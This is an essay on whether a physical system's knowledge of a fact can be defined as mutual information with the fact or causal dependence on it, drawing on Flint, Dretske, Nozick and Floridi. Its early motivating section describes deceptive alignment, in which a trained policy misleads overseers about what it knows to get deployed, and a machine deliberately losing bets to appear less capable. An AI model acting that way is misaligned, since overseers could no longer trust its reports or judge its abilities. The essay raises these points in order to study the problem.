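# Defining a physical system's knowledge of a fact by mutual information or causal dependence

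## What it would take to define a physical system's knowledge of a fact

A physical system's knowledge of a fact is a relation between the state of the system, such as a brain, a computer or a paper map, and the answer to a question about the world. Defining that relation is a problem in epistemology, the physics of information and, more recently, AI safety research. The problem is to state, given only a physical description of a system and its surroundings, what would make it true that the system knows a certain fact. Two obvious definitions are that a system knows a fact when its internal state is correlated with the fact, or when its state would have been different had the fact been different.

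Most philosophical analyses of knowledge start from a person who has beliefs and ask what turns a true belief into knowledge, with justification the traditional candidate. A physical description offers no beliefs to start from. Alex Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, asks what it would mean, in terms of physics alone, to claim that knowledge is accumulating in one region of a closed system. The first essay of that series, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), poses the question in three settings: a shipping container in which animals, plants and computers move about; a snapshot of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule; and a bare list of numbers that changes from one time step to the next. Whoever tests the claim does not know how the region encodes anything, where an agent might end and its environment begin,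 or which processes amount to computation. To say that a region of the container has come to know more, we need some way to say whether it knows a single fact, such as where the cat is.

Some physicists would regard the first definition as most of the answer. *Relational Quantum Mechanics is about Facts, not States* (2021) equates an observer's knowledge with the configuration of ink in notebooks, charges in computers and synapses in the brain, together with the correlation between these and whatever one can observe in the thing known. *Tractatus Quanticum* (2025) likewise describes knowledge as physically embodied correlation with the rest of the world. *The New Tractatus Program* (2026) accepts these correlations as a material precondition but argues that knowledge also requires interpretation, reliability and conditions of access. That seems right, but each of these additions would need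 a physical definition before we could apply it to the shipping container.

### Why asking the system is not enough

Flint wants a definition of knowledge that doesn't depend on asking the system what it knows, because some machines might mislead the questioner. Machine learning searches through many policies (rules that turn a machine's inputs into its outputs) and keeps one that performs well, but the people who run the search may understand very little of how that policy works. The policy could know more than they expect. In Flint's mild example, a robot vacuum cleaner has picked up detailed knowledge of how its owners behave. In the more serious case, which researchers call deceptive alignment, a policy comes to understand that it is in training and produces whatever outputs will persuade its overseers to deploy it, including answers to questions about what it knows.

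A commenter on the essay, duck_master, proposed offering the machine bets instead. Flint agreed that bets are a good measure when they are reliable, but pointed out that a machine might accept losses now to look less intelligent than it is. He therefore wants to look directly at the machine's internals, though he admits this may be impossible.

Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to state what it would take for a question-answering system, such as a debate with a human judge, to be better informed than any simpler computation C. This requires some account of what C believes. Christiano is content to learn the question-answering system's beliefs by asking it, but not C's, because asking would miss the beliefs of a native Spanish speaker or of anyone who answers dishonestly. He therefore collects several ascription procedures, which are rules for reading beliefs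 off a computation from the outside. One can treat C's outputs as answers in some encoding, or work out which beliefs would make its behaviour sensible if it were trying to achieve something. One can also reason about how its behaviour depends on the facts, which is the second definition above. Christiano admits all reasonable procedures rather than choosing among them. He considers it more natural to compare what two systems know, but writes, "I have no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief."

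Work on language models gives some support to both sides of the argument about asking. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that it is easy to catch a model asserting something and later contradicting it, and that there is no obvious evidence to settle which statement is the true belief if the model only converses. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Herrmann and Levinstein's argument that attributions of belief should meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and should not rest on a single verbal report. On the other side, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) fitted a statistical model with one hidden belief state per case to the answers that language models gave under 16 different prompts. For the most capable language models, the single state reconstructed the behaviour well, scoring above 0.90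 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the probabilities they stated in words were fairly good measurements of that state.

Asking a system what it knows may thus be a better test than its critics suppose. But a match between its words and its decisions does not rule out deception, because a deceptive machine chooses both with the observer in mind. Even if the test were reliable, we would still need a definition of knowledge, because an honest answer is evidence that the system knows something but leaves open what knowing consists of.

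### Facts and ensembles

A fact here is a question that has a definite answer in each situation under consideration, such as "Did the coin land heads?" The variable F represents the fact, and its value in each situation is the answer there. A second variable, S, represents the system's internal state. The ensemble is the set of situations over which F and S may vary, with a probability for each situation.

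On this treatment, a system knows whether something is so, relative to the ways it might have been otherwise. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) builds this into a formal theory. In that theory, a person knows that the sky is blue only if the history of the universe falls within some subset of all possible histories, because in other histories the sky is not blue.

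Skills fall outside this scheme. A cyclist can keep her balance without having the answer to any question about angles and speeds, and the two definitions don't apply to her until somebody names such a question. The line between skills and knowledge of facts is not sharp, though. Christiano suggests that one might infer from a chess program's moves a belief that a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is a turn's worth of progress). The definitions apply to the value of a pawn, because that is a question with an answer, but not to the program's strength at chess, which is a skill.

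### Entropy and mutual information

To make "correlated" exact one needs a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of F, in bits, is

H(F) = −Σ P(f) log₂ P(f),

where the sum runs over the possible answers f. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between S and F is the amount by which learning S reduces uncertainty about F:

I(S;F) = H(F) − H(F|S).

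Here H(F|S) is the average uncertainty about F that remains after learning S. Mutual information is symmetric because I(S;F) also equals H(S) + H(F) − H(S,F), where H(S,F) is the entropy of the pair.

Suppose a sensor reports the result of a fair coin toss but errs 10% of the time, whether the coin lands heads or tails. Before anyone reads the sensor, the uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit. If the sensor reads "heads", the coin is heads with probability 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. By symmetry, the same uncertainty remains if it reads "tails". The mutual information between the coin and the sensor is the reduction in uncertainty, about 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the sensor never erred and 0 if it erred half the time.

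*Relative Information, Relative Facts* (2025) proposes that one variable has information about another whenever their mutual information is above zero, and describes this as close to ordinary usage. For example, an airport panel has information about arrivals, a geological layer has information about ancient climate, and Mary has information about where Robert is. An outsider can be sure that Mary knows where Robert is without knowing what she would say if asked. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables are statistically dependent over the whole ensemble, and does not specify what the system represents on a given occasion.

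A single snapshot is not enough to determine the mutual information between two systems, because it depends on how their states vary together across many cases. Suppose a coin shows heads and a display reads "heads". The display could be a working sensor or a box with the word painted on it, which shares no information with the coin. Further throws would distinguish them, because only the sensor's reading would change with the coin. For a computer that searches a shipping container for an object, one would have to set up the container many times, with the object in different places, and record the object's location and the computer's state on each run.

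Since other runs are needed, we have to decide which ones to include. *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) defines the information in an event e as −log₂ P(e) relative to a space of possibilities, so the same physical event carries different amounts of information in different spaces. A system that could only have been in one state carries none, however complex it is. The proposal ties the probabilities to the alternatives physically open to the system given the laws and the initial conditions. This narrows the choice of runs but doesn't settle it. In a deterministic world, the exact laws and initial conditions leave only one alternative open, so somebody still has to decide how much of the starting state to vary, and a complete physical description of the system does not include that decision.

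### Observing and intervening

The second definition requires distinguishing observation from intervention. Observing a variable means learning its value and revising one's expectations about everything connected with it. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which leaves the variable's causes unchanged and lets its effects follow. S causally depends on F if S would have been different had an intervention made F different.

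Put two sensors, A and B, in front of the same coin, each with its own independent 10% error. Given that A reads "heads", B reads "heads" with probability 0.82 (both are right, 0.81, or both are wrong, 0.01), and the two sensors share about 0.32 bits. Now push A's needle to "heads" by hand. The coin stays as it was and B reads "heads" with probability 0.5. Writing do(A = heads) for the intervention, one has

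P(B = heads | A = heads) = 0.82, but P(B = heads | do(A = heads)) = 0.5.

The sensors are correlated because they share a cause, and neither depends causally on the other. But turning the coin over changes the likely readings of both. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021) applies this kind of intervention to a computer-driven go-kart. He imagines freezing the world as the kart enters a right turn, replacing the turn with a left one, and then watching how the kart performs.

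### What a definition has to achieve

Flint sets two general conditions for a definition of knowledge. The definition must imply that anything that exerts goal-directed influence over the future accumulates knowledge, and it may not take "agent" or "computer" as a basic notion, though it may define them along the way. For knowledge of a single fact, the requirements can be more specific. A definition should distinguish knowing a fact from merely carrying traces of it, distinguish true representations from false ones, apply to knowledge that nobody uses, and cover mathematical facts.

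Physical things constantly leave marks on one another. A rock in orbit around the Earth, for example, absorbs light reflected from human activity. duck_master was willing to accept that the rock, under a fine enough description, knows about that activity. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, and duck_master answered that a thing can still lack knowledge of a particular fact to which it has no relation. This position is consistent but of little use to someone with Flint's worry. He would be less concerned to find that his vacuum cleaner had stored videos of people than to find that it had a sophisticated model of human psychology, even if the videos held all the data needed to build the model. He is looking for information that is ready to be acted on. duck_master then suggested that information is ready in this sense when it is represented simply. Flint replied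 with the example of a piece of wood on which someone has carved the moon's path over many nights. The record is very simple, but it does not equip anyone to act in the way that a textbook of Newtonian mechanics does.

The requirement of truth would exclude a chart that shows a harbour on the wrong side of a headland. Wolpert adds that a device does not know the sky's colour if it can only ever indicate which colour the sky is not. There must be at least one history in which it correctly answers yes to the actual colour. It is less clear whether lucky accuracy counts as knowledge. Chloe Thompson, commenting on Flint's essay, imagined someone who puts a dot on a map at random and happens to hit the position of an object. Across many runs, the positions of such dots are independent of the object's position, so the mutual information between them is zero. Thompson suggested a measure that applies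 to one map and one object, with no ensemble. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object's position, minus the length of the shortest program that does so with the map as input. By that measure the lucky dot counts as knowledge. She thought this an advantage, since one could then assess an inscribed rock from outer space without knowing how the inscription came about. Most philosophers would disagree, because excluding luck is one of the few features that analyses of knowledge tend to share.

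In the example of unused knowledge, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone can use the map. Flint thinks it strange to deny that there was knowledge aboard. Charlie Steiner, in a comment, traced this intuition to our expectation that somebody will be able to read a map, and doubted that one could recover it from the positions of the map's atoms without a model of who might come across the map. If he is right, whether the map contains knowledge depends partly on things outside it. The example is also in tension with the demand about traces. The stored videos lacked readiness for action, but a definition can't require actual use, because that would exclude the map too. It has to require a capacity for use that is present even when nobody exercises it.

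People know mathematical facts as well as facts about coins and coastlines. duck_master did not know what 384,384 × 20,201 was until a calculator gave the answer, 7,764,941,184. Christiano's own example is a program that outputs 1 on the input 113327, which is prime. Setting mathematics aside would make the task easier, but it would cause a problem in the vacuum cleaner example. If the videos already hold the data for the model of human psychology, the machine that has built the model differs from the machine that has only stored the videos in what it has worked out. A definition that does not cover the results of calculation will have trouble telling them apart.

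## Knowledge as mutual information with the fact

If knowledge is correlation, a system S knows something about a fact F whenever I(S;F) is above zero. It knows F completely when I(S;F) equals H(F), because its state then leaves no uncertainty about F.

Suppose that an object is equally likely to be in any of eight positions in Flint's shipping container. The entropy of its position is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A computer with a camera checks the positions in order and, when it finds the object, writes the number of that position into its memory. Before the search, the memory is blank on every run, so the mutual information between the memory and the object's position is 0. After one look, the computer has found the object on one run in eight, and the mutual information is about 0.54 bits. After four looks, it has found the object on half the runs, leaving no uncertainty on those runs and 2 bits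 on the rest, where four positions remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, so the mutual information is 2 bits. It reaches the full 3 bits after seven looks, because a memory that is still blank then means the object is in the eighth position.

### The case for the definition

Any one-to-one recoding of S leaves I(S;F) unchanged, so the result is the same whether the memory stores the position in binary, in Roman numerals or in a code nobody has seen before. This is an advantage over Flint's first definition, under which a region gains knowledge as it comes to resemble its surroundings. That definition suits a paper map, which resembles a coastline, but not a computer that records what is inside a shipping container, because nothing in its memory looks like the container's interior.

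The experimenter also does not need to know that the thing in the container is a computer. She can compute the mutual information from a table of positions and physical configurations over many runs, without identifying an agent, a belief or a sensor.

Mutual information is hard to measure in practice because a computer has so many possible microscopic configurations that no two runs will ever show the same one. In a table of a thousand runs, each configuration would appear once, next to a single position, so the configuration would seem to determine the position exactly. The same would happen with a computer in another city. To avoid this, the experimenter must either run the system far more times than it has configurations, which is infeasible, or group the configurations beforehand, which requires deciding which physical differences matter.

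Some physicists treat the correlation as a basic physical relation that has nothing to do with minds. In *Tractatus Quanticus*, Covoni and Rovelli (2025) say that a is a fact relative to b when the probability of a given b is 1, so that reading b would settle a. In the container, the object's position becomes a fact relative to the computer's memory when the search ends, whether or not anyone looks at the memory. Covoni and Rovelli reserve the word "meaning" for information with biological or evolutionary relevance. *The New Tractatus Program* similarly distinguishes a physical perspective, which consists of interaction and correlation, from an epistemic one, which consists of information available to a knower. Even a single particle can have a physical perspective. Both works treat mutual information as the physical basis of knowledge, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are identical.

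In a comment on Flint's work, Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason), similarly suggests starting with basic definitions and building the complicated kinds of knowledge on top. In the broad sense, any physical object knows about something when the two share information. Demski explains tacit knowledge, or know-how, as the ability to take part successfully in a pattern. For example, a screw "knows how" to fit a threaded hole of the right size. An object learns, relative to some goal, if experience tends to increase the range of situations in which it meets that goal. Information is accessible if it makes the object better at meeting the goal. If a nearby event slightly rearranged a sleeping person's cells, her body would hold information about the event, but that information would not be accessible to her for any purpose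 she has.

### Dretske's stricter condition

The philosopher Fred Dretske set a higher standard in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his definition, a signal carries the information that a fact holds if the fact's probability is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that prior knowledge alone. Someone knows the fact when this information causes their belief in it. The definition is meant for contingent facts, since a mathematical truth has probability 1 before any signal arrives. According to *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990), Dretske's account attracted philosophers because it promised a way out of the Gettier problem, in which justified beliefs fall short of knowledge because they are true only by luck.

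Dretske's condition applies to a particular record on a particular occasion, whereas mutual information is an average over the ensemble. For example, if the computer has looked at four of the eight positions and its memory reads "3", the record carries the information that the object is at position 3. If its memory is still blank, the blank does not carry the information that the object is at position 6, even when the object is there. The mutual information of 2 bits is an average over both situations, so it does not show whether a particular record meets Dretske's condition.

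Dretske's standard requires certainty, so a sensor that misreports one coin toss in ten never carries the information that the coin landed heads. A camera that misplaces the object once in a thousand runs shares about 2.99 of the 3 bits with the object's position, yet it never carries the information that the object is in a particular place. Dretske set the standard this high because he thought that information should survive being copied. Suppose that five sensors, each right 90% of the time, pass on the result of a coin toss from one to the next. The last reading matches the coin only about 66% of the time. If 90% were good enough, each sensor would carry the information about its own input, but the last would not carry the information about how the coin landed.

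No real instrument can rule out every physical possibility, so Dretske counts only the relevant alternatives. The Informational Turn's *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* applies this to Barney, who looks at a real barn in a district that also has nine barn façades. He correctly believes he is looking at a barn, but he would have believed the same in front of a façade, so what he sees does not make it certain that he is looking at a barn. If he already knew which nine were façades, his belief would count as knowledge, even though the light reaching his eyes would be the same. A physical definition along these lines would therefore have to specify both the relevant alternatives and Barney's prior knowledge, which is the kind of thing being defined.

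### A record that is always wrong

Suppose another computer carries out the same search in the container but always writes down the next position along. It writes 4 when the object is at 3, and 1 when the object is at 8. All its records are false, but each one determines where the object is, so the mutual information is 3 bits, the same as for the accurate computer. A computer that doesn't use its camera and writes down a random number would be right one time in eight, but its mutual information would be 0.

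By Dretske's test, the record "4" carries the true information that the object is at position 3. It can't carry the false information that the object is at position 4, because he held that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck (quoted in Floridi's *Semantic information and the network theory of account*, 2012). Dretske can still deny that the computer knows where the object is. His *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) describes perceptual knowledge as an internal state whose content corresponds to the information that produced it. The record's content, "position 4", does not match the information that produced it, "position 3".

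This is the right verdict, but it depends on the record having the content "position 4", and a physical description of the memory does not supply any content. A robot arm connected to the computer will miss every time if it reaches for the position in the memory, but an arm whose program subtracts one first will always find the object. For the second arm, the record was always correct but in an unusual code. The memory is physically the same in both cases, so whether it misrepresents the position depends on the machinery that reads it.

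Because mutual information does not depend on how a machine encodes a fact, it cannot distinguish accurate records from systematically wrong ones. This may not matter to someone who mainly wants to know what a machine is capable of. A machine that stores every position shifted by one needs only a small program change to become accurate. A machine that deliberately disguised its records would be exactly what Flint is worried about, and mutual information would expose the disguise. But the definition then measures what an ideal reader could work out from the machine's state, which may be quite different from what the machine represents.

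### The computer's casing

Light from the object reaches the camera, but it also falls on everything else with a clear view of the object, including the computer's casing. Each photon that lands on the casing may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, so the pattern of disturbances there depends on the object's position. If the pattern determines the position, the casing shares 3 bits of mutual information with the position. On the simple definition, the casing then knows where the object is just as well as the computer does.

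Flint concluded that information is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge, because the information must also be useful and accessible. Rohin Shah, who summarised Flint's essays for an AI alignment newsletter, pointed out that almost any part of the world shares a lot of information with everything around it. Covoni and Rovelli likewise describe lasting traces as generic effects of physical interaction.

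Demski's notion of accessibility seems to distinguish the computer from the casing, since the computer's 3 bits help it do what its program is for, while the casing's 3 bits don't help it do anything. Flint liked the proposal but asked how to define a goal in physical terms. The question is hard to avoid, because the casing has many goals if any condition can count as one. For example, its marks help it meet the condition of having more broken bonds on the side that faces the object. We would need a reason to exclude that condition and keep the computer's, without appealing to the purposes of the people who built the computer.

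duck_master, the commenter who was willing to credit a rock with knowledge of human affairs under a fine enough description, sees no counterexample here. Considered as a quantum object, the rock holds a record of everything that has marked it, down to the sequence of tiny chips that gave it its shape. Considered as a macroscopic object, it holds only such things as its rough chemical composition and its largest fractures, because a macroscopic description discards the rest. The casing would then know the object's position under one description and not under another. That may well be true, but it turns the original question into a question about descriptions. Someone deciding whether to switch off a vacuum cleaner has to know which level of description is the one that matters for what the machine might do.

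### An uncertain prior

Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, doubted that the casing has the information at all. He compared the marks on it to a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key, as long as the message, that the sender uses only once. If the object's position is a string A of three binary digits and the key is a string B of three random binary digits, the encrypted message is C = A XOR B, which has a 1 wherever A and B differ. For example, if A is 101 and B is 011, then C is 110. Someone who sees only the 110 learns nothing about the position, because each of the eight possible positions has exactly one key that would produce 110, and all the keys are equally likely, so I(C;A) = 0. Someone who also has the key can recover the position exactly.

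For the casing, the key is everything else that affects the marks, such as stray light, heat and the original arrangement of the atoms. The marks reveal the position if the ensemble holds these influences fixed, but if they vary from run to run, the marks are noisy and the mutual information falls. Varma added that marks left by photons do seem to amount to knowledge for someone more certain about the other influences, and gave photographic film as an example.

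This explains a good deal, but the noise on a casing is unlikely to be as effective as a one-time pad. A pad hides the message completely because each digit of C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the digit of A. Suppose that each of many spots on the casing indicates whether the object is in the left or right half of the container, but noise makes each spot right only 51% of the time. A single spot carries about 0.0003 bits. If the noise at different spots is independent, a majority vote among 10,000 spots is right about 98% of the time, and a vote among 100,000 spots is wrong less than once in a billion runs. A casing has far more atoms than that. Unless the other influences cancel the signal exactly or affect all the spots together, most of the information about which half the object is in will survive.

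Varma's reply also makes the answer depend on whose prior we use. A physicist who had mapped every atom of the casing before the run could read the position off afterwards, but a passer-by could not. Both are outside the system, and the casing is the same for each. Flint wanted a test that used only the physical state of the container, but the reply gives a different result for each observer.

Encryption is an awkward case for the definition. Suppose the computer stores the object's encrypted position on one chip and the key on another. Each chip alone shares 0 bits with the object's position, and the pair shares 3. This is sensible if the computer can combine the chips. But the pair still shares 3 bits with the position if a thief has stolen both chips and does not know that they belong together. Floridi considers a messenger who carries an encrypted message that she does not understand.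 He thinks people could reasonably disagree about whether she holds the information in it, but that nobody could say she knows its contents, because that would require understanding them.

### Coarser measurement

The casing's information depends on very subtle physical differences, and another reader of Flint's essay expected it to disappear if one measured less precisely. The casing's shape and average temperature hardly change with the object's position, whereas the voltages in the computer's memory change a great deal. One could then define knowledge as the mutual information that remains under a coarse description of the system.

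However, coarseness is a poor guide to what counts as knowledge. Flint counts the genome as a store of knowledge about the environment in which an organism's ancestors lived, but each of its letters is a small group of atoms. A measurement too coarse to register the damage from single photons might miss the letters too. There are also large traces that no one would call knowledge. If sunlight fades a wall everywhere except behind a picture, the picture's former position is visible from across the room once it is taken down, but the wall does nothing with this information.

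The reply improves if we ask how robust a record is to small changes in the starting conditions. A computer clears its memory before it writes, so the record does not depend on what the memory held before. Moving a few atoms in a ship would not change the map its crew draws of the coast, but the marks that photons leave on a rock depend on exactly where the rock's atoms were. Varma's photographic film is robust like the computer's memory, because its manufacturer makes it as uniform as possible before anyone exposes it. Robustness seems to be a real feature of the records that people make on purpose, but it does not exclude the faded wall and would not exclude the majority vote of the spots on the casing.

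### Information about oneself

A system can also know facts about itself. Flint imagines a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw up a circuit diagram of its own processor, which is surely a case of gaining knowledge. The mutual information between the computer and itself, however, is

I(S;S) = H(S) − H(S|S) = H(S),

because nothing remains uncertain about a state once one has learned it. This is as high as it could possibly be before the microscope is even switched on. For a single fact, let F be the answer to "Is there a connection between these two transistors?", in an ensemble of computers with different wiring. The wiring is part of S, so I(S;F) equals H(F) from the start, and drawing the diagram adds nothing. A rock has the same perfect score for every fact about its own structure. It is, as Flint puts it, "a perfect map of itself".

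A commenter asked whether some part of the computer would be accumulating knowledge about the whole. Treating a part as the knower does help, because the memory shares no information with the processor's wiring until the microscope has examined it, and may share a great deal afterwards. It also fits a remark by Covoni and Rovelli that every perspective has a blind spot, the physical variables that embody it, which only another perspective can take in. On this approach, self-knowledge is always a relation between two parts of a system.

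But a rock can also be divided into parts. In a single crystal, the orientation of the atoms in one half can be inferred from their orientation in the other, so the halves share information and, by this definition, each would have knowledge of the other. Dividing the system into parts removes the trivial perfect score, but the problem of the casing remains, now within a single object.

### Digital abstraction layers

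Flint's own attempted repair, in *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* (2021), is to specify which physical differences should count. A digital abstraction layer groups a system's low-level configurations into high-level ones, so that knowing the current high-level configuration allows one to predict the next. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in many ways, but a programmer needs to know only whether the cell is "high" or "low". One can work out the computer's next instruction and its result from the highs and lows of all the cells, without knowing where any electron is. The genome has a layer of four letters, each worth 2 bits, over a much larger number of atomic arrangements.

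Most groupings do not have this property. Players of Conway's Game of Life have built a pattern in which blocks of many thousands of cells behave like single large cells that follow the same rules as the small ones. We can predict the next group if we group the board's configurations by which large cells are on, but not if we group them by whether each row has an odd or even number of live cells.

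*Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* proposes that knowledge is the mutual information between the high-level configurations of a digital abstraction layer within some region and the low-level configurations of the whole system. This definition counts the contents of genomes, computer memories and synapses as knowledge, and Flint intended it to exclude the marks that stray photons leave on a casing. It improves on coarse measurement because it selects a description by what that description can predict rather than by the size of the parts.

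The definition as it stands probably doesn't exclude the casing. Suppose some of the marks are permanent. We can group the casing's configurations by the position its marks indicate. Since the marks don't change, the group at the next moment will be the same as the group now, so it is predictable. A layer that only persists therefore satisfies the definition. Requiring the layer to also take part in further computation would exclude the casing, but it would exclude a printed map too.

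The proposal was also supposed to deal with self-knowledge. An entity would gain knowledge of itself when the mutual information between its own high-level and low-level configurations increased, as it seems to when a computer maps its own processor. A commenter pointed out the flaw. The low-level configuration determines the high-level one, so if X is the low-level configuration and g(X) the group it belongs to, then

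I(g(X);X) = H(g(X)) − H(g(X)|X) = H(g(X)).

The measure equals the entropy of the high-level configuration, so it rises by 3 bits whether the computer writes three digits about its wiring into a blank memory or writes down three coin tosses. Flint agreed that he had overlooked this and that the layers do not solve the problem of self-knowledge.

The same objection applies to his definition more widely than that exchange suggests. The whole system includes the region, so the system's low-level configuration determines the region's high-level configuration. By his definition, any computer that fills its memory with random digits therefore gains knowledge. For a single fact about something outside the region, we can avoid this problem by measuring I(g(S);F) instead, because it stays at 0 when the digits are random.

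### The camera that records everything

Even in that form, the definition has trouble with a computer that stores every image from its camera and does nothing else. Its memory is a proper digital abstraction layer. The images contain the object's position and much else, so the computer shares at least as much information with its surroundings as one that uses the images to build a model of those surroundings. If the computer replaced its images with such a model, this mutual information could never increase and would normally decrease. Flint finds this strange. He grants that the recorder has some knowledge, but thinks that turning observations into a model fit to act on should generally count as a gain in knowledge.

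A theorem called the data processing inequality shows why no choice of layer can help. If a computer builds a model M from recordings R alone, and R came from the world, then

I(M;F) ≤ I(R;F)

for every fact F. *The Telephone Theorem* applies the same inequality to the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. At each step, information about the original message can only decrease. Calculation is another such step. A program may of course contain some physics or psychology that its authors put there, in which case the model can be more informative than the recordings, though never more than the recordings and the program together.

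In the container, the recorder has 3 bits about the object's position spread over millions of pixel values. After an image-recognition program has run, the computer has the same 3 bits in one small number, so the mutual information hasn't changed. If the computer then deletes the images, it loses information about the colour of the walls and everything else the camera recorded, and the measure reflects only that loss. One of Flint's commenters observed that a valuable abstraction requires throwing some information away. A person who watches a street for an hour remembers far less of it than a video camera records, but can predict much better what will happen there next.

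The recorder's shortcoming has something to do with the work still needed to get an answer from its data. In a comment on Flint's first essay, Chloe Thompson compared two kinds of information that are hard to use, a map locked in a safe and a heap of sensor readings from a go-kart that has driven around the area. She thought a definition of knowledge should ignore the safe, since a map at the bottom of the sea is still a map, but should consider the work of extracting an answer from the readings. duck_master offered a more extreme case, a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes. A hash is a short string that is easy to compute from the data and practically impossible to reverse. The hashes may well share a great deal of information with the world, but nobody could act on it without breaking them. Mutual information counts everything that could be inferred with unlimited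 computation, so the images, the model and the hashes can all score equally well on the same fact.

Floridi instead attributes the shortfall to missing connections between facts. He imagines an Oracle who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a magic coin that always lands on the correct side, and a Scribe who writes the answers on a scroll. The scroll correlates perfectly with the truth, and it would have read differently had the truth been different. But Floridi says the Scribe is only informed that Germany is in Europe, and doesn't know it, because no entry can serve as evidence for another or help to explain it. In his view, information becomes knowledge when it belongs to a network of questions and answers that correctly accounts for it. This describes the difference between stored images and a model quite well. It seems too strong as a condition for knowing a single fact, at least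 when the aim is to predict what a machine will do, because a robot that could look up the object's position in such a scroll would find the object every time.

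## Knowledge as causal dependence on the fact

Mutual information describes how a system S and a fact F vary together over many runs. Under the second definition, which concerns what produces the system's state, S knows F when S's state would have been different had F been different.

The idea has an interventionist form and a counterfactual form. In the interventionist form, we set F to one answer and then to another, and see whether the probabilities of S's states change. S depends on F if

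P(S = s | do(F = f)) ≠ P(S = s | do(F = f′))

for some state s and some pair of answers f and f′. The counterfactual form concerns a single occasion. If a sensor read "heads" on this toss, would it have read "tails" had the coin landed tails?

The interventionist and counterfactual forms can give different results. Suppose that two sensors each report 90% of coin tosses correctly. One has a loose wire that reverses its reading on 10% of tosses. The other freezes on 20% of tosses and shows heads or tails at random, so it is right on the 80% where it works and on half of the rest. Each sensor shares 0.53 bits with the coin, and each reads "heads" with probability 0.9 if we set the coin to heads and 0.1 if we set it to tails. But whenever the sensor with the loose wire is right, its reading would have been different had the coin landed the other way. This is true of only eight-ninths of the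 other sensor's correct readings. In the remaining ninth, the sensor had frozen and matched the coin by chance. The counterfactual form can identify these chance matches, but mutual information and the interventionist form cannot.

### Nozick's tracking conditions

Robert Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged chapter of his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, adds two conditions to true belief. Someone who truly believes that p knows it when

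- if p were not true, she would not believe it, and
- if p were true, she would believe it.

Nozick says that such a belief "tracks" the truth. The second condition requires more than that p is true and she believes it, because Nozick applies it to a range of nearby situations in which p is true. He imagines a man who has floated in a tank all his life while psychologists stimulate his brain. One belief they give him is that he is floating in a tank. He meets the first condition, because if he were not in the tank, he would not believe that he was. He fails the second because the psychologists could have given him any belief they liked, so in some nearby situations he is in the tank but does not believe that he is. The case also shows why Nozick did not simply require the fact to cause the belief, since the man's being in the tank is part of the cause of his belief, yet he does not know that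 he is in it.

Nozick's standard is lower than Dretske's because only nearby situations count. A camera that misplaces an object once in a thousand runs can never give the certainty Dretske requires. But it can meet Nozick's conditions on the runs where it works, because a malfunction may be too remote a possibility to affect what the camera would have recorded if the object had been elsewhere. On this account, barn façades matter if one of them might have stood where the real barn stands, so façades in another country are irrelevant.

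Causal dependence has an advantage over correlation because we can judge it in a single case, without collecting statistics. A stopped clock that reads noon at noon doesn't depend on the time, since it would also have read noon at ten past. Likewise, the position of Chloe Thompson's random dot on a map doesn't depend on where the object is, since the dot would have been in the same place if the object had been somewhere else.

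The definition also works for facts that rarely vary. Suppose the object in Flint's shipping container is at position 3 on 999 runs in 1,000 and is otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other seven positions. The entropy of its position is then only about 0.014 bits, so no system can have more mutual information with it than that. But the computer that looks for the object still works exactly as it did when all eight positions were equally likely, and its memory depends just as much on the object's position.

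The computer that always writes down the next position along still satisfies the dependence condition, because its record changes whenever the object moves. Nozick can exclude it because his conditions refer to a belief that p. To apply those conditions to a system described only in physical terms, someone would first have to say which of its states count as believing that the object is at position 3.

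### The barometer and the storm

A fall in air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and brings a storm some hours later. If someone could disperse the storm clouds after the pressure had fallen, the needle would stay where it was, so the reading does not depend causally on the storm. But a sailor who looks at the barometer can surely know that a storm is coming. Requiring causal dependence on the fact would rule out this knowledge and most other knowledge of the future, since later events do not cause earlier beliefs.

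*Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington 2020) discusses a case with the same structure. Someone sees lightning nearby and concludes that she is about to hear thunder. To imagine that no thunder is coming, we can suppose either that the lightning never struck, in which case she would not expect thunder, or that it struck silently, in which case she still would. Philosophers call the first supposition a backtracking counterfactual, because it changes the past to account for a change in the present. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory of causation closely resembles Nozick's conditions, excluded backtracking. Barrington argues that Nozick has to allow it, because otherwise nobody would know that thunder was coming.

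Allowing it doesn't always help. In another of Barrington's examples, an official authorises a bomb that wipes out an entire country, and concludes that a friend who was there is dead. No one knows that a person can survive this bomb by standing on his head, covered in tin foil, with a mouth full of tomato juice, while humming the birthday song. Undoing the bombing would mean restoring a whole country, so the smallest change that leaves the friend alive is that he happened to be doing this. The official would then still believe him dead. By Nozick's conditions, the official therefore doesn't know that his friend is dead, which is hard to accept.

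Alvin Goldman's *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967) deals with forecasts more directly. Goldman requires an appropriate causal connection between the fact and the belief, which can run through a common cause. In his example, a man tells someone on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday. His intention causes both the trip and the listener's belief, so the listener can know on Sunday that he will go. Air pressure connects the barometer with the storm in the same way. To exclude accidental connections, Goldman adds that a person who relies on inference must correctly reconstruct the important links in the causal chain.

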